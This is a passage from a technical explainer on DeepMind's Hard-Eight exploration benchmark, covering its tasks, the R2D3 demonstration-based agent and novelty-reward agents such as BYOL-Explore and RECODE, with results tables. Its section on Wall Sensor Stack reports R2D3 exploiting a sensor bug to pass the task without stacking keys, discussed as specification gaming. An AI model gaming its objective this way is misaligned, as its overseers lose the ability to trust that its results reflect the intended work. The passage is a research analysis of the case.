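The agent also learns the rule slowly from the reward. Pushing in a wrong block scores zero, the same as pushing in none, so the agent has no difference in reward to learn from until it pushes in the right block by luck. A single success does not show that colour was the reason, because the block's position in the room or its distance from the recess could also explain it. The agent needs many successes to rule these out.

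Drawbridge requires a series of irreversible choices. The agent starts at one end of a branching network of platforms connected by drawbridges. On each platform it has to find the single key, choose one of several drawbridges, touch the key to that bridge's sensor and cross. Using the key destroys it, so the agent cannot open a second bridge from the same platform. The large apple is at the end of the network. Some routes also have small apples, and the agent's task is to choose the most rewarding route.

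If each of three platforms offered three bridges, there would be 27 routes, and the agent would take only one of them in each episode. The small apples move between episodes, so the agent could not rely on remembering which route gave the most reward. It has to look for the apples before it uses the key.

The small apples also make Drawbridge less sparse than the other tasks. An agent that crosses one bridge and finds a small apple learns that crossing bridges can lead to reward, long before it reaches the end. The small apples work somewhat like milestone rewards, but they mark good routes rather than completed steps, so an agent can complete steps on a poor route without finding any. A mistake may also be less serious in Drawbridge than in Push Blocks. Gulcehre and colleagues write that a wrong push in Push Blocks makes the level impossible, but they do not say this of a poor route in Drawbridge,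 where the agent may miss only some of the small apples.

### A colour at the other end of the hallway

Like the T-Maze, Remember Sensor has a cue at the start, a corridor and a choice at the far end. The agent starts near a sensor of a random colour. It has to note the colour, travel down a long hallway to a room full of blocks, pick out a matching one, carry it back and use it on the sensor to get access to the apple.

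In Remember Sensor, the agent cannot see the sensor from the block room, so if it forgets the colour, it has to go all the way back to check. In most of the other tasks, an agent with a poor memory can compensate by looking around again. In Wall Sensor, for instance, it can search the small room a second time if it forgets where the key is.

The figure also has to cross penalty sensors to pass between the hallway and the block room, and each crossing brings a small negative reward. As in the Deep Sea test, an agent may therefore learn from its early episodes to avoid the only route to the large apple.

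Because of the penalty, a negative score means that an agent reached the penalty sensors, while a zero suggests that it did not. Scores on the other tasks don't give researchers this information.

The task is hard even apart from memory. Its human attempts are the longest of the eight, and the agent has to hold a block all the way back down the hallway. The number, shapes and materials of the blocks change between episodes, so the agent has to recognise the right colour on many different objects. *BYOL-Explore* suggests that Remember Sensor and Push Blocks were especially hard for its agents because the objects vary more and because the agent has to remember an earlier cue, which makes credit assignment harder. This is a hypothesis, and the paper does not test either reason separately.

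An agent may not need memory to solve Remember Sensor. In Push Blocks a wrong choice of block is final, but the description of Remember Sensor includes no such rule. If the agent can return a wrong block and fetch another, it could forget the colour and still succeed by bringing back one block after another until the door opens. It would incur the penalty on every trip and need much more time, so remembering the colour is the better strategy. But an occasional success is weak evidence of memory, since the agent may have picked the right block by chance.

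### Finding a way through

In Navigate Cubes, the figure starts on one side of a large room, and the apple is on a raised platform on the other side. A wall of movable blocks runs across the middle. The figure has to dig through the wall, find a ramp, climb onto the platform and collect the apple. The task has no key, sensor or tool.

In Navigate Cubes, the agent still has to move blocks, but mostly it needs to reach places it has not been. An agent that tries to visit every part of the room will eventually find a way through the wall and up the ramp. In Wall Sensor, the same agent could visit every part of the first room without opening the door. *BYOL-Explore* also draws this distinction, arguing that Navigate Cubes requires exploration through space, while the other tasks require interaction with objects and the use of tools.

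Push Blocks falls between the two. The agent moves blocks by pushing them, so it doesn't need to keep hold of them, and an agent moving at random will sometimes nudge one. It also needs to control where the block goes and have a reason to prefer one colour.

An agent could therefore do well on Navigate Cubes with a method that fails on the other seven tasks. An average over all eight gives one-eighth of its weight to a kind of exploration that the others hardly test.

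### How much changes between episodes

An agent can't solve the tasks by memorising a sequence of actions, because the arrangements are random, but the variation is limited. The program draws colours, shapes and textures from a fixed set, and the floor plan is not listed among the random elements of any task. In Remember Sensor, the blocks are always in a room at the end of the hallway. An agent has to discover this during training, but can then head for the block room in every later episode without exploring.

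Navigate Cubes varies the least of the eight tasks. Its list of variations includes only the agent's starting position and direction, the colours and the materials. An agent may therefore be able to learn roughly where the ramp is, though it would still have to work out its own position from what it sees.

Obstacle Tower also varies the layout. Gulcehre and colleagues periodically tested each agent on an episode of the task it was training on. A good result shows that the agent can deal with a new arrangement of objects in a familiar kind of room, but not whether it could find a key in a building with a different plan.

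The tasks also separate two kinds of exploration. During training, the agent has to discover that keys open doors. Even after learning this, it has to search for the key in every episode, because the key's location changes. A high final score requires both, while a score of zero usually means that the agent never learned that keys open doors.

### The public release

DeepMind has released the suite in Docker containers, which package a program with the other software it needs so that it runs reliably on different computers. The simulation runs as a separate program, and the agent connects to it from outside. Ward and colleagues describe environments packaged this way as "configurable black-box servers".

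The agent's program first sends the server a request to create a world, then a request to join it. The server replies with a list of the available actions and observations. At each later step, the agent sends an action, and the server returns the observations the agent requested and indicates whether the episode has ended. DeepMind published the protocol for these messages, dm_env_rpc, as open-source software, along with a Python interface that makes it easier to use.

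An outside researcher can change everything on the agent's side of the connection, including the learning method, the action repeat, how the controls combine into a list of actions, and any novelty reward the agent calculates from its images. Inside the simulation, the researcher can change only the settings the designers made available.

Users can't see the scenes and rules inside a black-box server, which prevents some useful experiments. The most direct test of the argument about multiplying probabilities would be to remove one subgoal at a time and count how often an agent succeeds. In Baseball, that might mean putting the ball on the floor, then leaving the door open. Without access to the Unity project, researchers would have to rebuild the room to run this test.

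Milestone rewards are a little easier to add from outside. The observations show when the hand is holding something, so a researcher could reward the agent for picking up an object. In Baseball, though, this reading is the same for the stick and the ball, so rewarding each one separately would require a program that could tell them apart in the image even though their colours change.

Docker also tracks versions, so researchers can run an older environment alongside a newer one. This is useful for Wall Sensor Stack because Gulcehre and colleagues fixed its bug after their main experiments. An agent that scores well on the faulty version may never have stacked anything, so a score on this task is hard to interpret without knowing the version.

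Even with the containers, repeating the original experiments would take a lot of computing. In a speed test in *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, 16 copies of another first-person task produced a combined 9,982 frames per second on a computer with 36 processor cores and a graphics card. At that speed, a run of 10 billion steps on Hard-Eight, which requires 20 billion frames, would take 23 days, not counting the time to train the network. Testing one learning method with five runs on each of the eight tasks would take about two and a half years on that computer.

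## Experiments with agents that learn from human demonstrations

An agent that explores at random almost never reaches the apple, so it has almost no reward to learn from. A demonstration is a recording of a person performing the task using the same actions available to the agent. It can help because it usually contains both the reward and the steps that led to it. Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Hard-Eight together with an agent that learns from such recordings.

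### How R2D3 works

The agent, R2D3 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN from Demonstrations), is a form of DQN with a recurrent network. It has one learner, which trains the network, and 256 actors, which each play their own copy of the task. The actors send their experience to a shared store, called a replay buffer, in overlapping sequences of 80 decisions. A second replay buffer holds the human demonstrations, divided into sequences in the same way.

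The learner trains on batches of 32 sequences. For each sequence, it randomly chooses between a buffer of human demonstrations and a buffer of the agent's own experience. The demo ratio is the probability of choosing the demonstrations. Within each buffer, the learner more often samples sequences where its value estimates were furthest off.

The learner runs the network over the first 40 decisions of each sequence only to fill the network's memory, then trains on the other 40. It uses a form of Q-learning in which each update adds the rewards from five decisions to an estimate of the value of what follows. Value therefore moves back five decisions at a time, and it must do so about 50 times to get from the apple to the start of an average Baseball demonstration. The learner sends the actors a new copy of the network every 200 updates.

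Under this rule, the learner treats a human sequence like any other record of actions and their results, with no reward for imitating people. Some human sequences contain the apple, so the value estimates no longer stay at zero. The actors mostly choose the action with the highest estimate, which makes them more likely to approach a stick or a key. Once an actor reaches the apple by itself, that episode goes into the agent's own buffer, so the agent can also learn from its own successes.

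### What the agents learned

Three people recorded 100 demonstrations per task, about a third each. At the simulation's default speed, the Baseball demonstrations last 27 minutes in total, and those for all eight tasks last a little over four hours. R2D3 then trained on each task for at least 10 billion steps per run, which would take about 21 years at that speed.

Gulcehre and colleagues compared R2D3 with three other agents:

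- Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict which action a person took in each situation. It used the same recurrent network as R2D3 but learned only from the recordings and never practised.
- DQfD, short for Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations, is an earlier agent that had done well on hard Atari games. The version in this experiment was R2D3 with a network that has no memory.
- R2D2 is R2D3 without the demonstrations.

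None of the three baselines learned any of the eight tasks. Behaviour cloning and DQfD occasionally earned a reward on Drawbridge and Navigate Cubes, but too rarely to show up in the plots. R2D3 learned six of the eight tasks.

| Task | Average human score | Result for R2D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Sensor | 9.1 | All five runs learned it |
| Drawbridge | 12.3 | All five runs learned it |
| Navigate Cubes | 7.9 | All five runs learned it |
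| Baseball | 7.8 | Three of five runs had learned it after 4 billion steps |
| Push Blocks | 9.1 | Learned, but only after about 20 billion steps |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.6 | One of five runs learned it, by exploiting a bug |
| Throw Across | 5.4 | Not learned |
| Remember Sensor | 7.7 | Not learned |

DQfD's failure points to its lack of memory, because it differed from R2D3 only in its network, and Gulcehre and colleagues tuned its demo ratio too. It could not learn even Wall Sensor, where everything happens in or next to one small room. The behaviour cloning agent had memory but learned only from recordings, so it could not learn to recover when a small error took it somewhere no person had been. It also copied people's failures. About a fifth of the Baseball recordings ended without the apple, assuming the apple is worth 10 points.

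R2D3 matched or beat the average human score on four tasks. The main text lists these as Baseball, Drawbridge, Navigate Cubes and Wall Sensor, but the appendix lists Wall Sensor Stack instead of Drawbridge. Only one of the five runs on Wall Sensor Stack succeeded. That run beat the human score, but the average over all five must have been far below it, which may explain the discrepancy.

The human average is also fairly easy to beat. An agent that collects the apple in 80% of Baseball episodes exceeds it, even if the agent plays no better than a person who succeeds. However, the successful Baseball agents also became more efficient than the demonstrators, whose controls were awkward.

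### Why so little human data works best

To find out how much the agent should rely on the recordings, Gulcehre and colleagues trained 120 more agents, five for each combination of four demo ratios and the six tasks that R2D3 could learn. They counted an agent as successful if it collected the large apple in at least 75% of its last 25 episodes.

Lower ratios did better. A ratio of 1/256 worked best on Baseball, Navigate Cubes, Push Blocks and Wall Sensor Stack, while all four ratios worked about equally well on Drawbridge and Wall Sensor. With five agents per combination, luck could have affected the ranking on any one task, but the pattern across the suite is consistent.

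R2D3 draws the source of each sequence at random so that the share of human sequences can be as low as 1/256, an average of one in every eight batches of 32. If every batch had to include a fixed share of human sequences, the smallest possible share would be one in 32, which is eight times as much.

Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a higher ratio may cause overfitting, in which the network learns the details of particular recordings instead of what they have in common. This could easily happen because the human buffer is small. An average Baseball demonstration yields about six sequences, so the buffer holds roughly 600. At the ratio of 1/4 that DQfD originally used, the learner would draw about that many human sequences every 75 batches. At 1/256, it takes about 4,800 batches, and the rest of the training data keeps changing as the actors play.

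The result is still surprising, because the agent learns nothing at 0 and six tasks at 1/256. This fits the idea that the recordings mainly help the agent get started, and that it then learns mostly from its own experience.

### Guided exploration or copying

Gulcehre and colleagues argue that the demonstrations steer the agent's exploration towards useful parts of the task. They tested this by looking at what agents did before they could solve any of the tasks.

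In Push Blocks, plots of the agents' paths over 200 episodes show that R2D2 wandered around the whole room, while R2D3 stayed away from the walls and spent more time where the task takes place. These paths were recorded after about 5 billion steps, long before R2D3 was earning rewards regularly. Over the first 12 billion steps, R2D3 also moved the blocks much more than R2D2, which rarely pushed them, although R2D3 had not yet learned to choose the right colour.

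The five R2D3 runs all used the same 100 human demonstrations, but they explored very different areas, and the areas each run explored changed over time. The R2D2 runs explored similar areas to one another. The variation among the R2D3 runs suggests that the agent was not just replaying the demonstrations, since that would probably have made its runs more alike.

For Baseball, Gulcehre and colleagues listed the milestones on the way to the apple and counted how often five agents of each type reached them, again over 200 episodes. After half a billion steps, no agent had earned a reward in those episodes, but the R2D3 agents were already picking up the stick and raising it. The R2D2 agents rarely touched the stick, and touched it even less as training went on. By 4 billion steps, three R2D3 agents were getting the apple in almost every episode. The other two were stuck at knocking the ball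 off the plinth, the hardest step to learn.

Early progress of this kind greatly improves the agent's odds of success. In the example of seven subgoals with a probability of 0.05 each, if the demonstrations make the agent certain to find the stick and pick it up, only five uncertain subgoals remain. The agent can then expect about six successes in 20 million episodes instead of 0.016.

However, the milestone counts do not fully separate guided exploration from imperfect copying, because an agent that imitates people badly might also pick up the stick and then miss the ball. Behaviour cloning is the natural comparison, but the published counts cover only R2D2 and R2D3. Results on Remember Sensor hint that copying can produce part of the behaviour. Behaviour cloning, DQfD and R2D3 all received some negative scores there, which means they had walked down the hallway and crossed the penalty sensors.

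The later stages of training provide better evidence that R2D3 was not just copying the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning never earned more than occasional rewards, while R2D3 became more efficient than the human demonstrators and, in one task, found a solution that none of them had used.

### The bug in Wall Sensor Stack

The demonstrators all solved Wall Sensor Stack as intended, by stacking the two keys. R2D3 found that if it pressed a key against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed active after the key was gone. It could then walk through the open door without stacking anything.

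Only one of the five runs learned the task, but that run improved quickly and beat the human average. Gulcehre and colleagues then fixed the bug and confirmed that the agent could learn to stack the keys. They do not report how many runs succeeded or how long it took.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss similar cases, such as a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that finding a loophole is a good sign when the purpose is to develop learning algorithms, since the agent has achieved the objective in a new way, but a failure when someone wants the intended result. They attribute that failure to a mistake in the task's specification.

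By the first standard, R2D3's discovery of the bug is some of the best evidence that it explores, because no recording contained the trick. The recordings did show people touching keys to the sensor, though, and the trick was a small variation on that, so the discovery shows that R2D3 can explore behavior close to what people did. By the second standard, R2D3 solved five tasks as intended in the main experiment, not six.

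### Thirty more recordings for Throw Across

Gulcehre and colleagues first suggested that R2D3 failed on Throw Across and Remember Sensor because both tasks require a lot of memory. A follow-up experiment points to a simpler explanation for Throw Across. Only 54% of its demonstrations had succeeded, so the team collected 30 more. With all 130, R2D3 solved the task in every run.

The agent could still learn from the 46 failed recordings how to pick up a key or walk around the U-shaped room, but those recordings contained no reward to give those steps value. The success rate of the 30 new recordings is not reported. If all of them were successful, the number of recordings with a reward rose from 54 to 84. The improvement could have come from the additional successes or from showing the agent more arrangements of the room.

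In either case, R2D3 already had enough memory for Throw Across, since the same network failed completely with one set of recordings and succeeded in every run with a slightly larger one. A failure with demonstrations may therefore be due more to the recordings than to the agent. On Remember Sensor, a different follow-up changed the action repeat and the handling of memory, but the agent succeeded only occasionally.

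### What the agent still has to discover

The hardest thing to discover in Hard-Eight is that an object in one room is connected to an apple in another. R2D3 doesn't have to discover this, because its demonstrations show people carrying keys to sensors and collecting the apple. It still has to handle room arrangements that the demonstrators never faced, learn the physical skills, and work out which parts of the human behaviour matter. The failures of behaviour cloning and DQfD show that these problems are difficult, but only some of them are exploration problems.

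A single demonstration can remove the exploration problem in the Deep Sea grid, where the agent must go right at every row. Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Acme*, a description of DeepMind's software for building agents, by testing R2D3 and DQfD with demonstrations from a program that knew the best route. When they added randomness to the grid, they used ten demonstrations for every unit of its size, a fifth of them unsuccessful. They caution that comparing these agents with ones that had no demonstrations measures only how well these agents use the extra information.

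Hard-Eight lies between these cases and learning without demonstrations. Its rooms vary too much for one recording to contain the solution, but 100 recordings show every subgoal many times. R2D3's score suggests that an agent can build on rough guidance, and the comparison with R2D2, which scored zero, suggests how much that guidance helped. Neither score shows how R2D3 would do with demonstrations of only part of a task. One could test this by ending the Baseball recordings after the person picks up the stick, but the agent would then have no example of the reward and might do no better than R2D2.

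### Single demonstrations and saved states

By 2026, some agents needed only one demonstration per task. In *FlashRFCL*, Choi, Tao and Christensen (2026) trained simulated robots on 14 sparse-reward tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg into a hole. Given one demonstration of each task, their agent reached a success rate of nearly 100% within an hour of training.

The method starts the agent near the end of the demonstration, where it needs only a few more correct actions. Once the agent succeeds in ten consecutive attempts, the starting point moves back four steps, and this repeats until it reaches the beginning. The agent then practises from 1,024 starting arrangements, about half of them chosen with a preference for ones similar to the demonstration.

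Like milestone rewards, training backwards from the last subgoal makes the agent more likely to succeed, but it adds no reward. The agent first practises the last subgoal, then starts one subgoal earlier, so it never has to complete the whole chain by chance.

Choi and colleagues also removed the recorded actions and kept only the states the robot had passed through, and the results hardly changed. Their method therefore uses a demonstration mainly as a list of useful starting states, whereas R2D3 also needs the actions.

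This method requires a simulator that can place the world in any recorded state. The public version of Hard-Eight runs as a closed server, so outside researchers could use the method only if the benchmark's designers had provided such a function. Choi and colleagues also give their agent the full state of the world, while the Hard-Eight agent sees only what is in front of it. Restoring the room halfway through an episode would not restore that agent's memory of the first half.

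Two other methods require less of the simulator. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) takes intermediate goals from demonstrations and matches them to what the agent can currently do. The simulator has to recreate only the starting arrangement of each demonstration. In *Fill in the Blanks*, Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025) calculate value estimates from a few successful demonstrations and use them as targets early in training. This addresses the original difficulty directly, because the agent's early estimates give it a reason to prefer some actions to others.

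A single demonstration can also be enough when a task varies little between episodes. *OneDemo* (2026) describes a method that cuts one scripted demonstration into segments and adapts them to each new episode. On 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World suite, its best policies succeeded 92.7% of the time on average, within 200,000 interactions. Within a segment, the actions do not respond to what happens. Learning only the timing of the segments raised success from 67.3% to 89.7%. Tasks that can be solved by adapting one demonstration test exploration much less than Hard-Eight does, where the stick may be on the other side of the room.

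### Larger shares of recorded data

R2D3's two-buffer design is still in use, but its demo ratio is now unusual. *ROAD* (2026) reports that most current methods mix recorded and new data at a fixed ratio, and that several well-known ones use equal amounts of each. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives 50% for two of them. Choi and colleagues start at 50% too, then phase out the recordings as the agent masters them.

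The amount of recorded data may explain some of the difference. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared several ways of using demonstrations on robot-arm tasks and found that mixing the recordings directly into training, in equal shares, worked better than any other single strategy. Its agents had 5,000 to 10,000 recordings per task, which gave them far more variety to learn from than R2D3 had. But the study also used dense rewards, and its recordings came from an agent that had already learned the task. The finding supports R2D3's general design more than it contradicts the 1/256 ratio.

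### Replacing the demonstration

Researchers have also trained agents without demonstrations of the task. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) start a simulated robot in a wide range of situations: reaching for an object, touching it, holding it in the air, or with the object almost in its final place. The agent learns to connect these situations. In one task, it learned to flip a drawer over repeatedly and push it into a cabinet without grasping it firmly.

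In Baseball, this would mean starting some episodes with the stick in the figure's hand and others with the ball already on the floor. The designer would still reveal which objects matter, much as a demonstration does. Yin and colleagues also reward moving the hand towards the object and the object towards its goal, so their result does not show that varied starts alone can overcome a sparse reward.

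*SRPO* (2025) instead starts with a robot model that has already learned from many demonstrations, and reports that 200 steps of reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 48.9% to 99.2%. The method uses the model's own successful attempts to judge how far its failed attempts got. This works because the model succeeds about half the time from the start, so it soon has successes to compare with, whereas an untrained agent in Baseball has none.

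The tasks in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026), such as fetching objects and visiting rooms, require movement closer to that in Hard-Eight. The method starts from a pretrained policy and adds a learned reward for progress. On tasks from the policy's original training, it raised success by up to five percentage points over the best earlier method. This is small compared with the gain R2D3 got from demonstrations, which suggests that pretraining had already solved most of the exploration problem in those tasks.

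## Experiments with agents rewarded for novelty

Without demonstrations to show which objects matter, an agent has to find out by trying things, and a novelty reward encourages it to try. In Baseball, for example, the agent sees something new the first time it lifts the stick. If that earns a small reward, the agent will lift the stick again, and the more often it holds the stick, the more likely it is to hit the ball.

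A novelty reward can work like a set of milestone rewards without anyone having to design them. It is less efficient than real milestone rewards because the agent also receives it for irrelevant sights, such as an unfamiliar wall. It also fades as an event becomes familiar, so an agent that has learned to lift a stick, for example, may stop doing so before it finds a use for the stick.

### Prediction errors as rewards

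A common way to measure novelty is to train a network to predict something and use its error as the reward. The network learns from the agent's experience, so it predicts well in familiar situations and badly in new ones.

Predicting every pixel of the next image works poorly in complex scenes, so most methods predict features instead. The features are a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that a network f computes from an observation o. The methods differ mainly in where those features come from.

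ICM (Intrinsic Curiosity Module), which Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, learns its features by guessing actions. A network receives the features of two successive observations, o and o′, and estimates the probability p of each action the agent might have taken between them. Training adjusts this network and f together to minimise

−ln p(a | f(o), f(o′)),

where a is the action the agent really took. To make good guesses possible, f has to capture whatever the agent's actions change, and it can leave out the rest. Another network, g, predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The reward is the squared distance between that prediction and the result:

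r = ‖g(f(o), a) − f(o′)‖².

RND (random network distillation), which Yuri Burda and colleagues published in 2019, needs no actions and predicts nothing about the future. It uses a network f* whose weights are random and never change, and trains f to produce the same output for the same image. The reward is the difference that remains:

r = ‖f(o′) − f*(o′)‖².

Because f matches the random network closely on images like those it has trained on but not on unfamiliar ones, the reward depends only on how unfamiliar the view looks.

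BYOL-Explore predicts several steps ahead. One recurrent network summarises everything the agent has seen and done so far. Another starts from that summary and receives the agent's next actions, but no further images. From its output the agent predicts the features of the observation k steps later, for every k from 1 to 10 in the Hard-Eight experiments. The error of one such prediction is

L = ‖u − v‖²,

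where u is the prediction and v the features that the agent later observes, both scaled to length 1. L is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. Up to ten earlier predictions concern the same observation, and its novelty reward is the sum of their errors.

The target features v come from a slowly updated copy of the agent's encoder f. After each training step, the copy's new weights are an average of its old weights (99%) and the encoder's current weights (1%), so the influence of any old set of weights halves about every 69 steps. The copy starts with random weights, so the agent first learns to predict random features, much as in RND. To predict them, f has to encode information that helps to predict the future. The updates pass some of this information to the copy, which makes the next targets more informative.

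The agent divides the summed errors by their running standard deviation, then sets the reward to zero wherever the result is below its running average, so that it deals with the larger surprises first. It multiplies the remaining reward by 0.01 and adds it to the reward from the environment.

### One agent for all eight tasks

In one experiment, *BYOL-Explore* trained a single agent on the whole suite. Each episode used a task drawn at random, so each task supplied about an eighth of the agent's experience. The comparison agents used ICM or RND with the same learning algorithm and network design. Two more agents were BYOL-Explore with a single change, either predicting only one step ahead or keeping the target network random throughout training.

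The table gives each agent's highest score during training, averaged over three runs. In the last row, 0% is a random agent's score and 100% is the average human score, with higher scores capped at 100%.

| Task | Human average | BYOL-Explore | One-step prediction | Fixed random targets | RND | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate Cubes | 7.80 | 10.00 | 8.25 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 3.46 |
| Wall Sensor | 9.10 | 10.00 | 6.66 | 4.24 | 0.03 | 3.33 |
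| Baseball | 7.90 | 9.94 | 6.59 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Throw Across | 5.70 | 8.46 | 3.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drawbridge | 12.30 | 11.38 | 7.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.60 | 3.32 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Push Blocks | 8.40 | 1.86 | 1.05 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Remember Sensor | 7.60 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean clipped human-normalised score | 100% | 69.9% | 50.6% | 19.9% | 14.4% | 12.4% |

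BYOL-Explore scored above the human average on four tasks and close to it on Drawbridge. It learned without demonstrations, so it had to discover on its own that a key opens a door and that an apple lies behind the door. The result on Throw Across is the most surprising, because R2D3 needed extra demonstrations to learn that task.

Poorly chosen settings probably do not explain the weak results for ICM and RND. In the BYOL-Explore experiments, tuning each method separately raised scores slightly, as did giving both the rule that keeps only above-average rewards, but both methods stayed far behind BYOL-Explore. BYOL-Explore also did not benefit from training on eight tasks at once, since agents trained on one task each scored a little higher.

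Some of the averages are hard to interpret because they come from only three runs. If an apple is worth 10 points, one success and two failures give an average of about 3.33. This is ICM's score on Wall Sensor and almost exactly BYOL-Explore's on Wall Sensor Stack. One success in three runs is compatible with a chance of success anywhere between 1% and 91%.

BYOL-Explore's score of 1.86 on Push Blocks corresponds to getting an apple in about 19% of episodes. An agent that pushed in blocks of any colour could score as well. Such an agent would still have to learn which block to choose, and seeking more novelty would not necessarily help with that.

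### Exploring space and exploring objects

RND reached the maximum score on Navigate Cubes, where the agent mainly has to reach new places. It scored below 1 on each of the other seven tasks, which all depend on using objects.

*BYOL-Explore* attributes the contrast to RND's random features, arguing that predicting them leads an agent to seek out new places but not new ways of using objects. A plausible reason is that a random network gives no extra weight to changes that affect only a few pixels. Nearly every pixel changes when the figure turns or walks, but only a small part of the view changes when a key touches a sensor.

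*Just Cluster It* (2024) observes that changes in pixels from one moment to the next are less informative in 3D worlds than in 2D games. Its method groups images by their features and counts how often the agent visits each group. The features come from either a random network or DINO, a pretrained image model.

The agent with fixed random targets is better evidence than RND because it differs from BYOL-Explore in only one setting. It still predicts ten steps ahead and drops the smaller rewards. But it too reached the maximum on Navigate Cubes and scored close to zero on most other tasks, so the features are the likely cause. Predicting the agent's own learned features probably requires f to record whether the hand holds a key, since only a held key moves with the view.

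Two results complicate this explanation. The agent with fixed targets averaged 4.24 on Wall Sensor, so random features do not prevent an agent from using a key. ICM learns its features, yet it did worse than RND on Navigate Cubes and solved no task reliably. ICM predicts only one step ahead, and its features need to capture only what helps identify a single action.

The scores also don't show how far the failing agents got. Counting milestones, as Gulcehre and colleagues did for R2D3 in Baseball, could show whether RND's agent ever picked up a key.

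Predicting further ahead also helped. Limiting prediction to one step lowered the mean from 69.9% to 50.6%, and scores rose steadily as the horizon grew from 1 to 16 steps. On the ten hardest Atari exploration games, the one-step version scored slightly higher than the full one, 97.5% against 93.6%. An Atari screen shows most of the game at once, so the next frame already contains the result of an action. In a first-person view, the next frame is mostly the current one shifted a little, and the agent may be facing away from the door when it opens.

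Dropping the smaller rewards made much less difference: without this rule, the mean on Hard-Eight was 65.5%.

### Novelty without the apple's reward

When BYOL-Explore received only its novelty reward, it rarely reached the goal. It earned some points on Wall Sensor and Drawbridge but did poorly on most other tasks. The novelty reward helps the agent find the apple for the first time, but the agent still needs the reward from the apple to keep going back.

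The score is also an unfair measure of this agent. Collecting the apple ends the episode, which stops the agent from finding anything else new. Since the agent gets no reward for the apple itself, it may get more reward overall by leaving the apple alone, even if it has learned to open the door.

Montezuma's Revenge has a more direct measure, the number of rooms the agent enters. Without any reward from the game, BYOL-Explore entered more than 20 of the 24 rooms on average, compared with 17 in the best published result for RND. Hard-Eight has no equivalent, since most of the discoveries in it are uses for objects rather than new places.

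### Counting visits with RECODE

A reward based on prediction error depends on a network that learns too slowly to adapt within an episode. When the network forgets a place, the agent is rewarded as if that place were new. Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2024) count visits instead in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, using RECODE (Robust Exploration via Clustering-based Online Density Estimation), a method that first appeared in 2023.

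In a small world, an agent can count its visits N to each state and give itself a reward of 1/√N, which shrinks with every visit. In a 3D world, it almost never sees the same image twice, so RECODE counts visits to similar images. Its memory on Hard-Eight holds 200,000 clusters, each with a position m in the space of features and a count c. For an observation with features e, the soft visit count is a sum over all clusters:

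N(e) = Σ (1 + c) · K(m, e).

The weight K measures similarity. With d² as a running estimate of the typical squared distance between a new observation and its nearest clusters, and ε as a constant,

K(m, e) = 1 / (1 + ‖e − m‖² / (ε d²))

for clusters closer than d, and zero for all others. The reward is then

r = 1 / (√N(e) + 0.01),

which the agent divides by its running standard deviation. If an observation falls exactly on a cluster with a count of 99 and no other cluster is near, N is 100 and the reward before scaling is about 0.1. If no cluster is near at all, N is zero and the reward is 100.

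RECODE updates its memory after each observation. Normally the nearest cluster moves slightly towards the new observation, and its count goes up by 1. An observation far from every cluster has a 20% chance of starting a new one, so a single unusual observation usually doesn't add a cluster. To make room for a new cluster, RECODE removes an old one, usually one with a low count, and adds its count to the nearest neighbour. All counts also shrink by 0.3% at every step, because the encoder keeps changing during training and clusters that no longer match anything the agent sees would otherwise stay in memory.

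All copies of the agent share this memory. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached back over thousands of episodes.

The counts are only as reliable as the features they are based on. Saade and colleagues note that an agent can often guess its last action from a trivial cue, such as how far one object shifted between two images. Features learned this way may contain nothing about where the figure is or what it saw earlier. Their alternative, CASM (Coupled Action-State Masking), makes the guessing harder. It gives a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, a whole sequence of observations and actions, but hides either the observation or the action at each step. On Hard-Eight, it hid the observation in 80% of cases. The network can fill the gaps only if the features of the remaining images carry information about the wider surroundings.

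### What better features added

To find out whether the counts or the features mattered more, Saade and colleagues also tested an earlier method, NGU (Never Give Up). NGU combines two measures of novelty. It compares each observation with a memory of the current episode, which it erases when the episode ends, and it uses RND to measure novelty over all of training. They ran both NGU and RECODE first with ICM's type of features, which are learned by predicting one action at a time, and then with CASM's. The base agent was otherwise the same. Unlike the main BYOL-Explore experiment, this one trained a separate agent for each task, again with three runs.

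| Task | Human average | NGU, one-step features | NGU, CASM | RECODE, one-step features | RECODE, CASM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate Cubes | 7.80 | 3.33 | 9.76 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Wall Sensor | 9.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Baseball | 7.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Drawbridge | 12.30 | 0.00 | 4.15 | 12.41 | 12.86 |
| Throw Across | 5.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.72 |
| Push Blocks | 8.40 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 4.06 |
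| Wall Sensor Stack | 8.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remember Sensor | 7.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With each score divided by the human average and capped at 100%, the mean rose from about 5% to 17% for NGU and from about 52% to 69% for RECODE when the features were improved. Replacing NGU with RECODE made a larger difference. With one-step features, it raised the number of tasks on which the agent scored above the human average from zero to four.

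CASM helped NGU mainly on Navigate Cubes, which is also the task where RND does well. NGU uses RND to measure long-term novelty. RND works on the raw images, so better features can improve only NGU's measure of novelty within an episode. RECODE uses the same features for both measures, and with CASM it also learned Throw Across and did about four times as well on Push Blocks.

Another test removed the masking, so the network received every observation and every action. The additional context still gave better results than one-step features, but RECODE no longer solved Push Blocks. The network predicted actions with fewer errors than under either of the other methods because the problem was easier, but the features it learned were less useful than those learned with masking.

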